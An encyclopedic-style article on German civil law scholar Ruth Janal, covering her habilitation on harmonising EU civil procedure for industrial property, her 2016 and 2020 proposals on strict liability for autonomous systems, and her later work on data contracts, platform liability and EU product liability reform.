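# Ruth Janal: career and work in civil law and technology law

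## Education, doctorate and habilitation, to the Berlin professorship of 2014

Ruth Janal (born 1974) is a German professor of civil law who works on technology, intellectual property and court procedure. She holds the chair for intellectual property and economic law (*Chair Civil Law VIII*) at the University of Bayreuth. She is best known for a 2016 proposal that whoever uses an autonomous system, such as a robot, should pay for the harm it does even if nobody was careless.

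Civil law here means the law between private parties (contract, tort, property), as opposed to criminal and public law. Fault-based liability is a duty to pay damages that arises only if the person acted carelessly or intentionally, while strict liability does not require fault. German universities award the doctorate in law (*Promotion*, Dr. iur.) for a thesis. A scholar then qualifies for a professorship through the habilitation, which requires a second, larger thesis.

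### From Freiburg to Berlin

Janal studied law at the University of Freiburg and took a Master of Laws in media, communication and information technology law at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, according to the biographical note in her *Europäisches Zivilverfahrensrecht und Gewerblicher Rechtsschutz* (2015). She did her *Rechtsreferendariat*, the practical traineeship that German lawyers complete before their second state examination, at the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court. She received her doctorate in 2003.

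She then worked at the Freie Universität Berlin. A university staff page, *Wiss. Ass. Dr. Ruth Janal*, lists her as an academic assistant, a usual post for someone preparing a habilitation, and links to the professor Helmut Grothe. Grothe headed the university's institute for private international law (the rules on which country's law governs a cross-border case), international civil procedure and comparative law. He supervised her habilitation thesis, and Martin Schwab wrote the second report on it. In autumn 2010 Janal had a research stay at the University of Bristol Law School, which she says contributed substantially to the success of the thesis.

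The Berlin law department accepted her habilitation thesis in the winter semester of 2014, eleven years after her doctorate. She became a professor there the same year, covering civil law, private international law, comparative law, industrial property law and information law, and held the post until she moved to Bayreuth.

Janal had written on procedure before her habilitation thesis. Her record in the library catalogue VIAF, *Janal, Ruth*, lists a book in English on the procedure that civil courts in England, France and Germany follow when they enforce EC competition law. Since the title refers to EC rather than EU law, the book probably dates from before December 2009, when the Treaty of Lisbon replaced the European Community with the Union. Its subject is close to that of the thesis. Companies in all three countries are subject to the same European competition rules, but anyone suing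 over a breach must follow English, French or German procedure.

### The habilitation thesis

By 2014 the EU had harmonised a good deal of substantive private law, which determines who owes what to whom. National courts still worked largely under their own procedural codes, which determine how a court establishes the facts and what it can order. A trade mark owner could therefore hold much the same right in Munich and London but find it far easier to enforce in one city than in the other. Janal considers, over 920 pages, whether the EU should harmonise enforcement as well.

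She asks how far the Union's power to legislate extends to civil procedure, whether the advantages of harmonisation outweigh the disruption that isolated European rules cause in national codes, and, if harmonisation is worth having, how the Union should pursue it. The second question explains the book's length, because weighing the disruption to a procedural code requires first describing how the code works.

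The subject was topical because the European Community had gained the power to harmonise cross-border procedure only in 1999, through the Treaty of Amsterdam. Until then, the member states had dealt with it by treaty. A special summit in Tampere in October 1999 was followed by a series of regulations on jurisdiction, the service of documents, the taking of evidence and the enforcement of judgments. In her preface, Janal recalls that the English judge Lord Denning in 1974 compared European law to an incoming tide. She writes that civil procedure stayed almost dry for another 25 years before a spring tide came.

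Her test case is industrial property, which includes patents, trade marks, registered designs and similar rights. People can use an invention or a brand in many places at once, but the legal right in it ends at the border of the state that grants it. A company that sells a copied machine in five countries may therefore infringe five separate patents, which could in principle belong to five different owners. Janal calls such rights both an obstacle to the single market and a motor of it, because they split the market along national lines but also protect the investment on which European firms compete.

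Janal had further reasons for the choice. The 2004 Enforcement Directive, which covers intellectual property, was the first EU act to consist mainly of rules on national civil procedure that also applied to purely domestic cases. She expected it to serve as a model, citing the 2014 directive on damages for competition infringements and a Commission proposal on trade secrets. Industrial property was also the only substantive field that the Commission singled out when preparing to revise the main EU regulation on jurisdiction and judgments. Finally, most member states had agreed in 2013 to set up a Unified Patent Court, the first specialised European court for civil disputes.

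A drawback of this choice is that patent litigation is expensive, technical and often international, so what works there may not work for a dispute over a builder's bill. Janal recognises this and devotes a subsection to the special procedural features of industrial property. She also discusses the sector-by-sector unification of procedure as a problem in itself.

### Comparing German and English procedure

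The first large part of the book, some 260 pages, deals with the Enforcement Directive. Janal takes its main instruments one at a time: interim measures, the production of evidence, the preservation of evidence, and information about where infringing goods come from and where they go. For each, she works out what the directive requires and how much room it leaves, then sets out and compares English and German law. She asks whether each country has implemented the directive faithfully, whether its rules take fair account of both sides' interests, how much harmonisation has resulted, and what the legislator should change. A twenty-page appendix introduces English procedure to German readers who do not know it.

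Her treatment of freezing orders illustrates this. A patent owner who sues for damages may wait a year or more for judgment, and the defendant can empty its bank accounts in the meantime. For infringements on a commercial scale, the directive therefore requires member states to let their courts seize assets provisionally and to give the courts access to the defendant's bank, financial and commercial documents.

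English courts use the freezing injunction, which forbids the defendant to dispose of its assets, usually up to a stated sum. The applicant has to show a good arguable case and a real risk that the assets will disappear. A defendant who disobeys is in contempt of court and can be fined or imprisoned, and a bank that knows of the order and helps to break it risks penalties too. Because the injunction binds the defendant rather than the assets, the judge can extend it to assets anywhere in the world. It does not give the applicant priority over the defendant's other creditors.

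The German counterpart is the *dinglicher Arrest*, an attachment of property. The applicant must show credibly, but need not fully prove, that the money claim exists and that a later judgment would be hard to enforce without the order. The order is then enforced against particular assets, such as an account or a machine. The creditor acquires a security right in those assets that ranks ahead of later creditors, which gives the German applicant an advantage over the English one.

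A creditor can only attach assets it can find. English judges commonly support a freezing injunction by ordering the defendant to disclose what it owns and where. In Germany, the patent owner has to rely on special claims in the intellectual property statutes for the production of financial documents, and has to specify the documents it wants, which is hard when it has never seen them.

English and German courts can both act without warning the defendant, so both systems must protect a defendant who has not been heard. An English applicant must also tell the judge the points against its own case, while German law relies on the parties' general duty to tell the truth. If the order should not have been granted, the English applicant must compensate the defendant because it promised the court it would. The German applicant is strictly liable under the code of civil procedure, so it must pay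 even if it was not careless.

Two countries can comply with the same article of a directive and still give patent owners quite different tools. For interim measures, Janal considers more detailed European rules and clearer limits on member states' choices. She also considers specifying more precisely when the deadline for starting the main action begins to run and against which intermediaries, such as internet providers, courts may order measures.

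English and German law differ even more on evidence. English parties ordinarily must disclose relevant documents, even those that harm their case, although the courts restrict this in patent disputes. German law has long disfavoured such orders. A patent owner needs a legal claim to inspect a particular object and must show that infringement is sufficiently likely. German courts have developed a workaround known as the Düsseldorf practice, which combines an independent evidence procedure with an interim injunction. A court-appointed expert inspects the suspect machine or process, and the court then decides whether the patent owner may see the report, since it may contain the other side's trade secrets. Janal examines both the uses and the criticism of this practice.

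### Across borders

A freezing order for accounts in another country is of little use unless the courts there will enforce it. Janal therefore devotes the longest part of the book, more than 400 pages, to jurisdiction, parallel proceedings, service, evidence abroad and the free movement of judgments.

A freezing order is effective because it takes the defendant by surprise, but the Court of Justice held long ago that an order made without hearing the defendant cannot be recognised or enforced in other member states under the European rules. The revised regulation of 2012 kept this restriction in substance, since the defendant must receive the order before anyone enforces it abroad. The same regulation also excludes interim orders from a court that has no jurisdiction over the main dispute. In 2014 the Union created a separate European order for the preservation of bank accounts, which offers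 creditors both surprise and cross-border enforcement. Janal discusses the choice this gives creditors between the two routes and the risk that a creditor might enforce twice.

The converse problem arises when an English court bars a defendant in contempt from defending the action at all and then gives judgment for the claimant, and a German court must decide whether to enforce that judgment. Janal tests the judgment against German public policy (*ordre public*), which includes the right to a hearing. She distinguishes exclusions that serve to move the case forward from those that are purely a means of pressure, and associates the latter with a breach of public policy.

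Only the courts of the state that granted a patent may rule on its validity, but defendants in infringement cases routinely argue that the patent is invalid. In 2006 the Court of Justice decided in *GAT v LuK* that this exclusive jurisdiction applies even when the defendant raises invalidity merely as a defence. Janal examines what a German court should do when a defendant raises this defence against a claim for infringement of a French patent. The court can decline jurisdiction, stay the case until the French courts have ruled, or proceed and disregard the objection, and she considers several possible justifications for the last option. The question remained open for another decade, until the Court of Justice held in *BSH Hausgeräte v Electrolux* in February 2025 that the infringement court at the defendant's home keeps its jurisdiction.

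### The Unified Patent Court and her assessment

A single court for European patents would avoid many of these difficulties, and the last long chapter concerns the plan for one. The Unified Patent Court did not open until June 2023, so Janal had to work from the treaty and draft rules of procedure. She was still correcting proofs in May 2015 when the Court of Justice dismissed Spain's actions against the patent package. She presents the procedure as efficient for commercial disputes but criticises gaps in the rules, the wide discretion of the court's divisions and a lack of fairness between the parties. With this discretion, a local division may decide on infringement and validity together, or it may send the validity question to the central division, which brings back the separation familiar from Germany.

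Janal answers her three opening questions in a set of theses at the end of the book, and her framing of the earlier chapters indicates some of the answers. The first lesson she lists from the Enforcement Directive is the Union's "missing" power to legislate, which suggests a negative answer for procedure in purely domestic cases. She counts disruptive intrusions into national procedure among the defects of both the directive and the cross-border regulations. The options she considers for the future include full harmonisation, common minimum standards, convergence through case law and a codification of European civil procedure.

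After Brexit, England is no longer bound by the EU regulations whose effects Janal traced there, and the United Kingdom withdrew from the Unified Patent Court in 2020. Her comparison can still help test whether one European text can produce the same result in two legal traditions. She returned to the subject in a chapter of just over thirty pages on harmonising procedure in intellectual property disputes, for the second edition of a German handbook on European procedural law. By then the handbook also had a separate chapter on Brexit.

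## Her proposal on liability for robots and autonomous systems, from 2016

Soon after her habilitation, Janal applied the same comparative method to tort law, which determines when someone who harms a stranger has to pay damages. Gless and Seelmann (2016) published her chapter in *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, with other papers from two events on robots and the law at the University of Basel. The chapter covers machines as simple as robot vacuum cleaners and toys, and pure software such as a search engine's autocomplete function. Janal calls them all intelligent agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks autonomously, whether or not they have a physical body. Whoever uses one is the principal (*Geschäftsherr*), a word that German lawyers normally use for someone who has another person do a job.

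### The flooded garden

Janal's running example is a "smart garden hub" that waters a private garden. The hub stores data on how much water different plants need, reads sensors for sun, temperature, humidity, wind and soil, and fetches forecasts from the nearest weather station. It uses this information to calculate how much water is needed and switches the sprinklers on and off. The owner can override it with an app. A more advanced version could learn from the owner's habits, for instance by keeping the sprinklers off on sunny evenings because the owner usually eats on the terrace then.

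While the owner is on the other side of the world for four weeks, the system floods the neighbour's land and badly damages his building. A sensor, pipe or sprinkler may have failed, or the hub's own hardware or software. The weather station may have supplied wrong data, or the data may have been lost in transmission. The owner's toddler may have got hold of her phone and turned on the sprinklers by pressing icons. Or the owner may have skipped a security update, and a teenager in the neighbourhood may have hacked the hub.

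Different people could be responsible in each case, but the neighbour sees only the water and normally cannot find out what went wrong. The obvious person to sue is therefore the owner. Janal looks for a rule for such cases in two existing models, liability for things and liability for helpers.

She also considers a comparison with children, whose decisions are likewise immature and hard to predict, but rejects it. Liability rules for minors have to leave them room to develop and to take on responsibility step by step, an aim that does not apply to a sprinkler system. Janal wants a learning machine to develop only within its programming and its unforeseen actions to remain under human control.

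### Liability for things

French law is the most favourable to the neighbour. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. Lawyers originally read this sentence only as an introduction to the rules on animals and buildings, but the courts turned it into a presumption of fault in the late nineteenth century and into strict liability in the early twentieth. The thing need not be dangerous. If it was moving and came into contact with the victim, the courts presume that it played an active part in the damage, and the keeper must prove a defence such as force majeure or the victim's own fault.

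The keeper (*gardien*) is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. A thief becomes the keeper of what he steals. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, even allowed a claim against a small child who fell off a swing while holding a stick and injured another child's eye.

Under these rules, the garden owner would have to pay. But some French authors argue that nobody controls a thing that an intelligent agent steers, so its owner may not count as its keeper. Pure software is also a problem, because storing a program on a data carrier is not enough to bring the damage it causes under the rule.

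German law has no general rule of this kind. Strict liability applies to keepers of motor vehicles under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act and to people who keep animals for pleasure under section 833 of the Civil Code. The neighbour would have to rely on section 823 of the Code, which requires fault. The courts have softened this requirement by imposing duties to monitor sources of danger. Since a burst hose can ruin a building, they expect people to watch washing machines and water connections closely. Janal concludes that the garden owner would have breached such a duty.

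In England not even the keeper of a car is strictly liable. The neighbour would have to sue in negligence and show that the owner broke a duty of care towards him, which Janal thinks he probably could. She notes that English judges have sometimes stretched negligence as well. In *Roberts v Ramsbottom* the High Court held a driver liable although a slight stroke shortly after he set off had impaired his control of the car. The Court of Appeal later declined to hold liable a driver who did not know he was ill, since this would have amounted to strict liability.

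On Janal's reading, the neighbour has good prospects in all three countries even without reform. She objects that German and English courts reach this result by demanding more and more care.

### Liability for helpers

Janal also looks at liability for helpers because the hub replaces the gardener's judgement as well as his physical work. If a human gardener had flooded the land while working under the owner's instructions, French law would hold her strictly liable for his wrong. French courts often apply this rule even to deliberate offences.

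In Germany, section 831 of the Civil Code presumes that the owner herself was at fault, but she escapes liability if she proves that she chose, directed and supervised the gardener carefully. The legislature wanted to protect private households and small businesses. German lawyers now generally find the rule too narrow, and the courts work around it by extending contractual liability and imposing strict duties on how businesses organise themselves.

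English courts apply vicarious liability, so the owner is liable for the gardener's tort if their relationship resembles employment and the tort is closely connected with it. She is generally not liable for an independent contractor's torts unless the task involves a "non-delegable duty". Despite the name, a person can delegate such a duty, but remains fully liable if the contractor is careless. English courts recognise these duties for especially hazardous activities and for the protection of people in one's care, so ordinary gardening is unlikely to qualify.

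All of these rules apply only if the helper did something wrong. A machine cannot be careless, so applying them to machines requires another standard for judging what a machine did.

### Why the principal should pay

Janal bases her proposal on the maxim *eius damnum, cuius commodum*, meaning that whoever benefits should also bear the damage. People who delegate tasks extend their own reach, whether they use a tool, a person or a program. She finds it unconvincing to hold the owner responsible for the gardener's mistake but not for the hub's mistake in the same job.

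This comparison works best in France. Under section 831, a German owner who chose and supervised her gardener well is not liable for him, so strict liability for the hub would leave her worse off than if she had hired a person. In Germany, the argument therefore rests mainly on the maxim.

Janal concedes that duties of care are more flexible, since a court can weigh the risks and uses of a particular system. She still prefers strict liability because it is clear and makes principals aware that they need insurance. If courts expanded duties of care, they would have to define them case by case, and nobody could know in advance what the duties required. Most laypeople also cannot monitor software. They can react to error messages and obvious malfunctions, but this does not prevent unexpected behaviour.

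Her third reason, which seems to me the strongest, is that people use intelligent agents so that they do not have to be present.

A duty to stay near the sprinklers, like the one German courts impose for washing machines, would defeat the purpose of the hub and often amount to strict liability anyway. If the courts required only occasional checks, the neighbour could bear the loss while the owner kept the benefit.

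Janal replies to French authors who doubt that the principal has control. She argues that people direct intelligent agents just as they direct things, animals and helpers. The risk of losing control does not rule out liability, as the rules on animals show.

She also considers leaving the victim to sue the developer or the operator (*Betreiber*), the party with continuing control of the system, for example of its updates and data supply. But the neighbour can hardly tell whether the hub malfunctioned or somebody pressed the wrong button. He may also struggle to identify the operator, and enforcing a judgment abroad can be expensive, a problem Janal knew from her habilitation thesis.

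Several German authors had suggested making the machine itself liable and requiring insurance to cover it. Janal sees no gain in this. A human would still have to take out the insurance and authorise payments on the machine's behalf. Any money assigned to the machine could only cover premiums and damages and would otherwise sit unused. For details, she refers to her 2016 article with Sabine Gless in *Juristische Rundschau* on highly automated and autonomous driving, which also discusses the operator's role and liability.

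Social insurance is the only alternative Janal finds interesting. A public insurer would compensate victims, funded by contributions from keepers, manufacturers or both. New Zealand has replaced civil liability for accidental injuries with such a scheme. Janal expects social insurance to be politically feasible only where society particularly wants people to use intelligent agents, such as in medical technology.

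### How far the liability would reach

A strict rule for intelligent agents needs a limit so that it doesn't cover every lawnmower. Janal considers limiting it by how physically dangerous the thing is, but prefers to limit it by how autonomous the software is. That way, nobody has to establish whether the hub's program runs in the garden or in the cloud, and the rule can also apply to agents without a body. German and English law have also deliberately avoided general liability for things. To respect that decision, a court would have to ask in any case whether an intelligent agent was controlling the thing. How much autonomy is enough remains open, which is a real gap because even a simple timer can water a garden without human help.

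It is also unclear whether the principal should answer for every accident involving such a machine or only for those caused by its autonomy. A rule based on autonomy should cover only the latter, but the neighbour would then have to prove what went wrong. As a compromise, Janal suggests reversing the burden of proof, so that the principal is strictly liable unless she shows that the system's autonomy did not cause the damage. She could do so, for example, by proving that an ordinary pipe had burst.

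Janal defines the danger of autonomy as materialising when the system does not act as it reasonably should, whether because of its programming, an unforeseen learning effect or bad data. Careful human conduct is the minimum standard, and the system must also meet the current state of science and technology. She does not settle whether that means the state at the time of purchase or whether people can expect regular updates. Under her proposal, the principal is strictly liable, but liability still depends on a judgement about how well the machine performed.

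If the agent steers a thing, the principal is the thing's keeper, who has physical control over it and uses it in their own interest. Janal would hold the keeper liable even if a hacker takes over, because losing technical control is a typical risk of using such systems. This is stricter than the German rule for stolen cars, under which the original keeper is usually not liable unless their own fault made the theft possible. She argues that the liability is not unlimited, because the keeper can still cut off the power, though this option is of little use to an owner who is far away.

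For agents that do not control a separate thing, such as automatic bidding software, the principal is whoever has the power to direct them, often the developer or operator rather than the customer. If two parties direct the same agent, both may be liable for the whole damage. Unlike an employer, the principal cannot object that the agent acted outside its duties, because a program has no affairs or assets of its own. Janal leaves open how mature a principal must be, which is a pressing question for toy robots and care robots.

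### The 2020 chapter

Janal returned to the subject in *Extra-Contractual Liability for Wrongs Committed by Autonomous Systems* (2020), a chapter in *Algorithms and Law*, edited by Martin Ebers and Susana Navas. She asks what counts as a "wrong" by an autonomous system and what standard of care people can reasonably expect of it. She again rejects legal personality for robots and also considers product liability inadequate.

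In 2016, Janal treated the keeper as the central defendant for systems that control a physical object. Her main change by 2020 was to propose that the operator be strictly liable alongside the keeper. The neighbour could then sue either the garden owner or the company that keeps the hub's software running. She also considers liability privileges for operators of systems that learn from their users' data, presumably because these operators have less influence over what the system learns.

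### Objections from Harke, Zech and Wagner

Jan Dirk Harke, who writes on Roman slave-owners' liability in the volume by Gless and Seelmann, takes a different view of the user's burden. A Roman whose slave caused damage without his involvement could pay or hand the slave over to the victim, so he never lost more than the slave. Harke explains this limit by slavery's role in the Roman economy. Unlimited liability would have forced owners to supervise their slaves constantly, and the victims belonged to the same society that profited from slavery.

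Harke does not want to revive the handover rule, because nobody could sensibly put a value on one unit of a networked system. He keeps only the idea of spreading the risk. He argues that if society wants or accepts an intelligent agent, the individual user should not face unlimited liability for its autonomous failures. Compulsory insurance should replace enough of the user's personal liability to keep the risk manageable.

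Janal also relies on insurance, but in her model the owner remains personally liable and insurance only helps the owner pay. This matters most when the damage exceeds the cover, because the owner would then have to pay the rest, whereas under Harke's approach the neighbour might have to bear part of it. Still, her openness to social insurance brings her closer to Harke than her main proposal alone would.

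In the chapter after Janal's, Herbert Zech sees no current need for new strict liability except for self-driving vehicles. He would first clarify how fault-based liability applies to people who use robots.

Gerhard Wagner, a professor of civil law in Berlin, argued in 2020 for strengthening manufacturers' liability instead. As systems become more autonomous, users have less influence over what they do, while manufacturers shape their behaviour through design and updates. Liability is supposed to encourage precautions, so it should fall on those who can take them. The objection is serious because Janal herself stresses that laypeople cannot monitor software. Her case for suing the owner rests more on fairness and on the victim's difficulties in court than on preventing accidents. The two approaches are compatible, since an owner who has compensated the neighbour can try to recover the money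 from the manufacturer. Under Janal's rule, the owner, rather than the neighbour, would then have to find out what went wrong.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has so far followed Wagner's approach more than Janal's. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, including companies that provide data and support in the background. But the European Commission's proposal for an AI Liability Directive, in September 2022, kept fault as the basis for liability. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year.

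The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) remains in place and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software. Courts must consider a product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. They can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer, among others, which partly addresses Janal's concern about litigation abroad.

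Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the Directive. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. The *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union corrected that date by one day. The German government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), replaces the Product Liability Act of 1989. Wagner gave the Bundestag committee an expert opinion on the bill. The Bundestag passed it in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). From 9 December, the new law covers apps, software and AI systems, and consumers can also claim for lost data, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

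For a hub sold after that date, the neighbour has a claim against the manufacturer if the software was defective or if the hub learned something that made it unsafe. The manufacturer is also liable if the teenager got in because it had provided no security update. But if the owner failed to install an available update, or her toddler turned on the sprinklers, the neighbour will probably have to rely on a fault-based claim against her. So the problem Janal started from remains, and he still needs some idea of what happened, although the new presumptions make this easier.

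The Directive does not prevent Germany from adding strict liability for users on other grounds, but the bill does not do so. The German insurers' association (GDV) welcomed this restraint in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, noting that the draft implements the Directive one to one.

Germany extends strict keeper liability elsewhere, but by type of vehicle. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act already covers self-driving cars, regardless of who or what is steering. Hausding (2026) reports in *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* that in July 2026 the Bundestag was also considering a government bill on keeper liability for e-scooters, intended to make claims easier for accident victims. Janal's test would cover the irrigation hub, whose owner remains liable only for fault, but not an ordinary e-scooter, which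 has no autonomy.

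## The Bayreuth chair and her work on data, online platforms and AI regulation

Janal moved from the Freie Universität Berlin to the University of Bayreuth between 2016 and the spring of 2018. She was lecturing in Bayreuth by 10 April 2018, according to Universität Bayreuth's course list, *Lehrveranstaltungen im Sommersemester 2018*. That June, Universität Bayreuth (2018) advertised several half-time research posts at her chair, to start in August. She had probably not been there long, since new chairholders often have to hire a whole team.

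The chair's official name is *Lehrstuhl für Bürgerliches Recht, Immaterialgüter- und Wirtschaftsrecht*, or *Zivilrecht VIII* for short. *Chair of Civil Law VIII*, its entry in the German research directory GERiT, gives the English as civil law, intellectual property law and business law. *Immaterialgüterrecht* includes copyright, unlike industrial property, which her Berlin professorship covered.

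### Teaching

Janal's main lecture course covers the general part of the law of obligations, the rules that apply to contracts of every kind and to many other private debts. Students learn, for example, what a buyer can demand when the seller delivers late. She taught the course in 2018 and 2019, and Universität Bayreuth advertised for tutors for her 2026 course (*Stellenausschreibung*, 2025). The tutors discuss cases with a small group every second week and mark the students' written solutions in the weeks between.

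In 2018 and 2019 she also ran a summer practice course for the civil law papers of the state examination. Students wrote a five-hour paper on each of seven Friday afternoons, and she went through each one with them about a month later. Universität Bayreuth's *Lehrveranstaltungen im Sommersemester 2019* lists an evening course she taught on technology law for industrial engineers, who combine engineering with business studies. VIAF lists under her name a booklet from that summer's children's university, on computer games, lightsabres, dangerous animals, apps and the law.

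Her later teaching has moved towards digital consumer contracts. For the winter of 2024/25 she offered a seminar on electronic commerce in the German Civil Code. Most of these rules implement three EU directives, on electronic commerce, consumer rights and digital content. In the seminar notice, *Der elektronische Geschäftsverkehr im Bürgerlichen Gesetzbuch*, Janal asks how the rules fit together and whether they protect consumers effectively. Her sixteen topics include the buttons websites must provide for ordering and for cancelling a subscription. Another is the withdrawal button, which EU law has required since June 2026 for online contracts with a consumer right of withdrawal.

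The smart garden hub from Janal's 2016 chapter is a good with digital elements, meaning a physical product that needs software to work. Since 2022, a German business that sells such a hub to a consumer has had to provide updates, including security updates, for as long as the consumer can reasonably expect them. The owner therefore has a contractual claim to the regular updates that Janal was unsure about in 2016, but only against the seller. The neighbour has no such claim because he or she is not a party to the contract.

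In January 2024 Janal signed the preface to a new edition of a textbook, probably the revision book on consumer protection law that VIAF lists. In the preface, she says she no longer uses only masculine forms for people in general, but alternates between feminine and masculine ones (Janal, 2024).

### Technology law in Bayreuth

The University of Bayreuth has a research centre for this field, the Bayreuth Center for Law and Technology. Janal's chair links to it on a separate page, *Forschungsstelle "Bayreuth Center for Law and Technology"*, which does not mention her holding any office there.

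Janal organised a lecture series on technology law with Michael Grünberger, who then held a neighbouring chair in Bayreuth, and Franz Hofmann of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). According to FAU's *Ringvorlesung Technikrecht 4.0*, the three wanted to work out what technology law research should address in the twenty-first century and to bring academics and industry together. The lectures alternated between Erlangen and Bayreuth.

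The first speaker in the series, in summer 2018, was Michael Grupp of the company Lexalgo. Later, a computer scientist spoke on usable data protection, a lawyer on brain stimulation and human rights, and Raphaële Xenidis on algorithmic discrimination in Europe. In the winter of 2022/23, Karen Lee from Sydney, where Janal had taken her master's degree, asked what the EU could learn from Australia's rules on platforms' payments to news publishers. The series had ended by February 2024.

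### Data and the notion of contract

Janal's 2016 proposal on liability concerned people who have no contract with each other. Her next major text on digital technology, *Fishing for an Agreement* (2017), deals with data access and what counts as a contract. It is a chapter of about twenty pages in a volume on trading data edited by Lohsse and others. Universität Passau lists it as essential reading on data law, alongside the European Commission's proposal for a Data Act.

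The problem is easiest to see with a service that costs no money. Someone opens a news site, clicks away the cookie banner and reads an article, while the site records what she reads and uses that data to sell advertising. This looks like an exchange, since she gives the company access to valuable data and gets an article in return. But a contract under German law requires two matching declarations, and each side must appear to the other to want to be legally bound. A reader who clicks away a banner may not give that impression. English law also requires consideration, meaning each side must give something in return for the other's promise.

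If there is a contract, the reader may have rights when the service is defective. But finding a contract too readily could turn every visit to a website into a deal that the visitor never thought about. Data protection law adds a difficulty, because people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, while parties to a contract are normally expected to keep their promises.

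The question was topical in 2017 because the EU was negotiating a directive on digital content. The Commission's 2015 draft covered consumers who "actively" provided data instead of money, so it would have protected someone who typed in her address but not someone whose browser merely sent it. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected to treating personal data as a means of payment, and the 2019 directive no longer describes data as counter-performance. It covers consumers who provide personal data, except where the trader needs the data only to supply the service or comply with the law.

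The EU legislature left the formation of contracts to the member states, though. If a trader collects only device information or browsing history, the directive applies only if national law treats this as a contract or the member state has extended the rules to it. Germany has since clarified that the contract remains valid if a consumer withdraws her consent. The trader may sometimes end it but cannot claim damages from her. The consequences are now fairly clear, but the question in Janal's title, when a contract exists at all, still has to be answered case by case. She returned to the subject with a 2024/25 seminar topic on how the Civil Code's rules on digital products apply when consumers do not pay in money.

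Katharina Wunner's doctoral thesis, *Ein regulatives Vertragsrecht für die Datenwirtschaft*, deals with the corresponding problem in industry. A modern machine tool records its own temperature, speed and wear. The factory that runs it, its manufacturer and an independent repair firm could all use the data, but often only the manufacturer has access. Wunner begins with an economic analysis and finds that industry uses such data less well than it could and that the data markets are failing for lack of access.

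Lawyers had mostly discussed two remedies, ownership of data and statutory rights of access. Wunner proposes contract law as a third. However, a contract between manufacturer and factory normally concerns only those two parties, so the repair firm's interests don't count. She therefore gives up the classical idea that a contract draws its force only from the will of the parties. On her view, contract law must also take account of the institutions and society around a contract, and she works out conditions of access at each of these levels.

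The university accepted the thesis in March 2022 (Wunner, 2022, *Ein regulatives Vertragsrecht für die Datenwirtschaft*), and the thesis won the Carl-Gareis-Preis. The University of Bayreuth lists it under Janal's chair, but the summary is on the website of Grünberger's chair, so Janal may not have been the supervisor. Wunner's list of publications, *Veröffentlichungen und Vorträge* (Universität Bayreuth), is on the website of Janal's chair, which suggests that Wunner has worked there.

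The EU has since chosen a statutory right of access, combined with rules on contracts. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, users of a connected product can demand the data it generates and have the data sent to a third party, such as a repair firm. The company that holds the data may use non-personal data only under a contract with the user.

An owner of Janal's garden hub can now ask for its sensor records. These might help her prove that the system's autonomy did not cause the flood, as Janal's rule would require her to do. The neighbour has no such right because he is not the user.

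### Identifying anonymous users

Martina Kasch's *Auskunftsansprüche gegen Diensteanbieter der Informationsgesellschaft* is the one thesis that Janal certainly supervised. Kasch (2023) thanks Janal for her supervision and names Grünberger as the second examiner. Kasch asks when someone whose rights an anonymous internet user has infringed can make a service provider reveal that user's identity. In her habilitation thesis, Janal had examined a similar instrument, the right to information about where infringing goods come from.

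Suppose someone uploads a photographer's pictures under an invented user name. The platform may have a name and an email address, but both can be false. It may also have stored the IP address, the number under which the device was connected to the internet. Most private connections change this number from time to time, so the photographer also needs the exact time of the upload. She then has to ask the access provider, which can match the number and time to a customer only if it still has the records. Even then, she learns only who pays for the connection, and a relative or flatmate may have uploaded the pictures.

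German law treats these steps differently. Intellectual property statutes give the photographer a claim against providers under certain conditions, such as an obvious infringement, and a court must first allow an access provider to use its connection data. A victim of insults must rely on a narrower claim to account details, such as names, under the data protection law for digital services. Kasch examines whether the general duty of good faith in section 242 of the Civil Code can fill the gaps, and whether the victim's claim is compatible with data protection.

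Kasch also considers two ways around the problem. The victim can report a crime and ask to see the prosecutor's file, though prosecutors may drop minor cases. Alternatively, the law can require the provider to delete or block the content. She discusses the danger that providers would then block too much, and their lack of legitimacy to decide what people may say. Her last chapter develops a general claim to information that the legislature could adopt.

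The book is volume 8 of *digital | recht*, an open-access series supported by the University of Trier that covers intellectual property, IT, media, data and competition law. In 2023, its seven editors included Janal and Herbert Zech, who had disagreed with her about strict liability for robots.

### The Digital Services Act

Much of Kasch's problem would disappear if victims could sue the platform. EU law has restricted this since the eCommerce Directive of 2000. A company that stores other people's content is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it removes the content quickly once it finds out. Janal had already worked on related questions in a text on ways to stop "virtual word-of-mouth", which VIAF lists.

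In December 2020 the Commission proposed a successor, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Janal criticised the draft in a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog on 7 September 2021, the last day of an online symposium on the power of large technology companies. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *To Break Up or Regulate Big Tech?* (2021) collects the symposium's contributions.

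In *Eyes Wide Open*, Janal (2021) compares intermediaries to spiders in the web of the internet. They build the web, connect people through it and live on what it catches. She accepts that the directive of 2000 achieved its aim of protecting a young industry from liability so that it could grow. But some of these companies now have an influence on the economy, public debate and people's lives that nobody foresaw.

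Verfassungsblog's *Eyes Wide Open* (2021) summarises Janal's view that the new law has to deal with a "gordian knot" of fundamental rights and public interests. The law must fit the way intermediaries work today and leave room for future technology, and she thought the draft did neither well enough.

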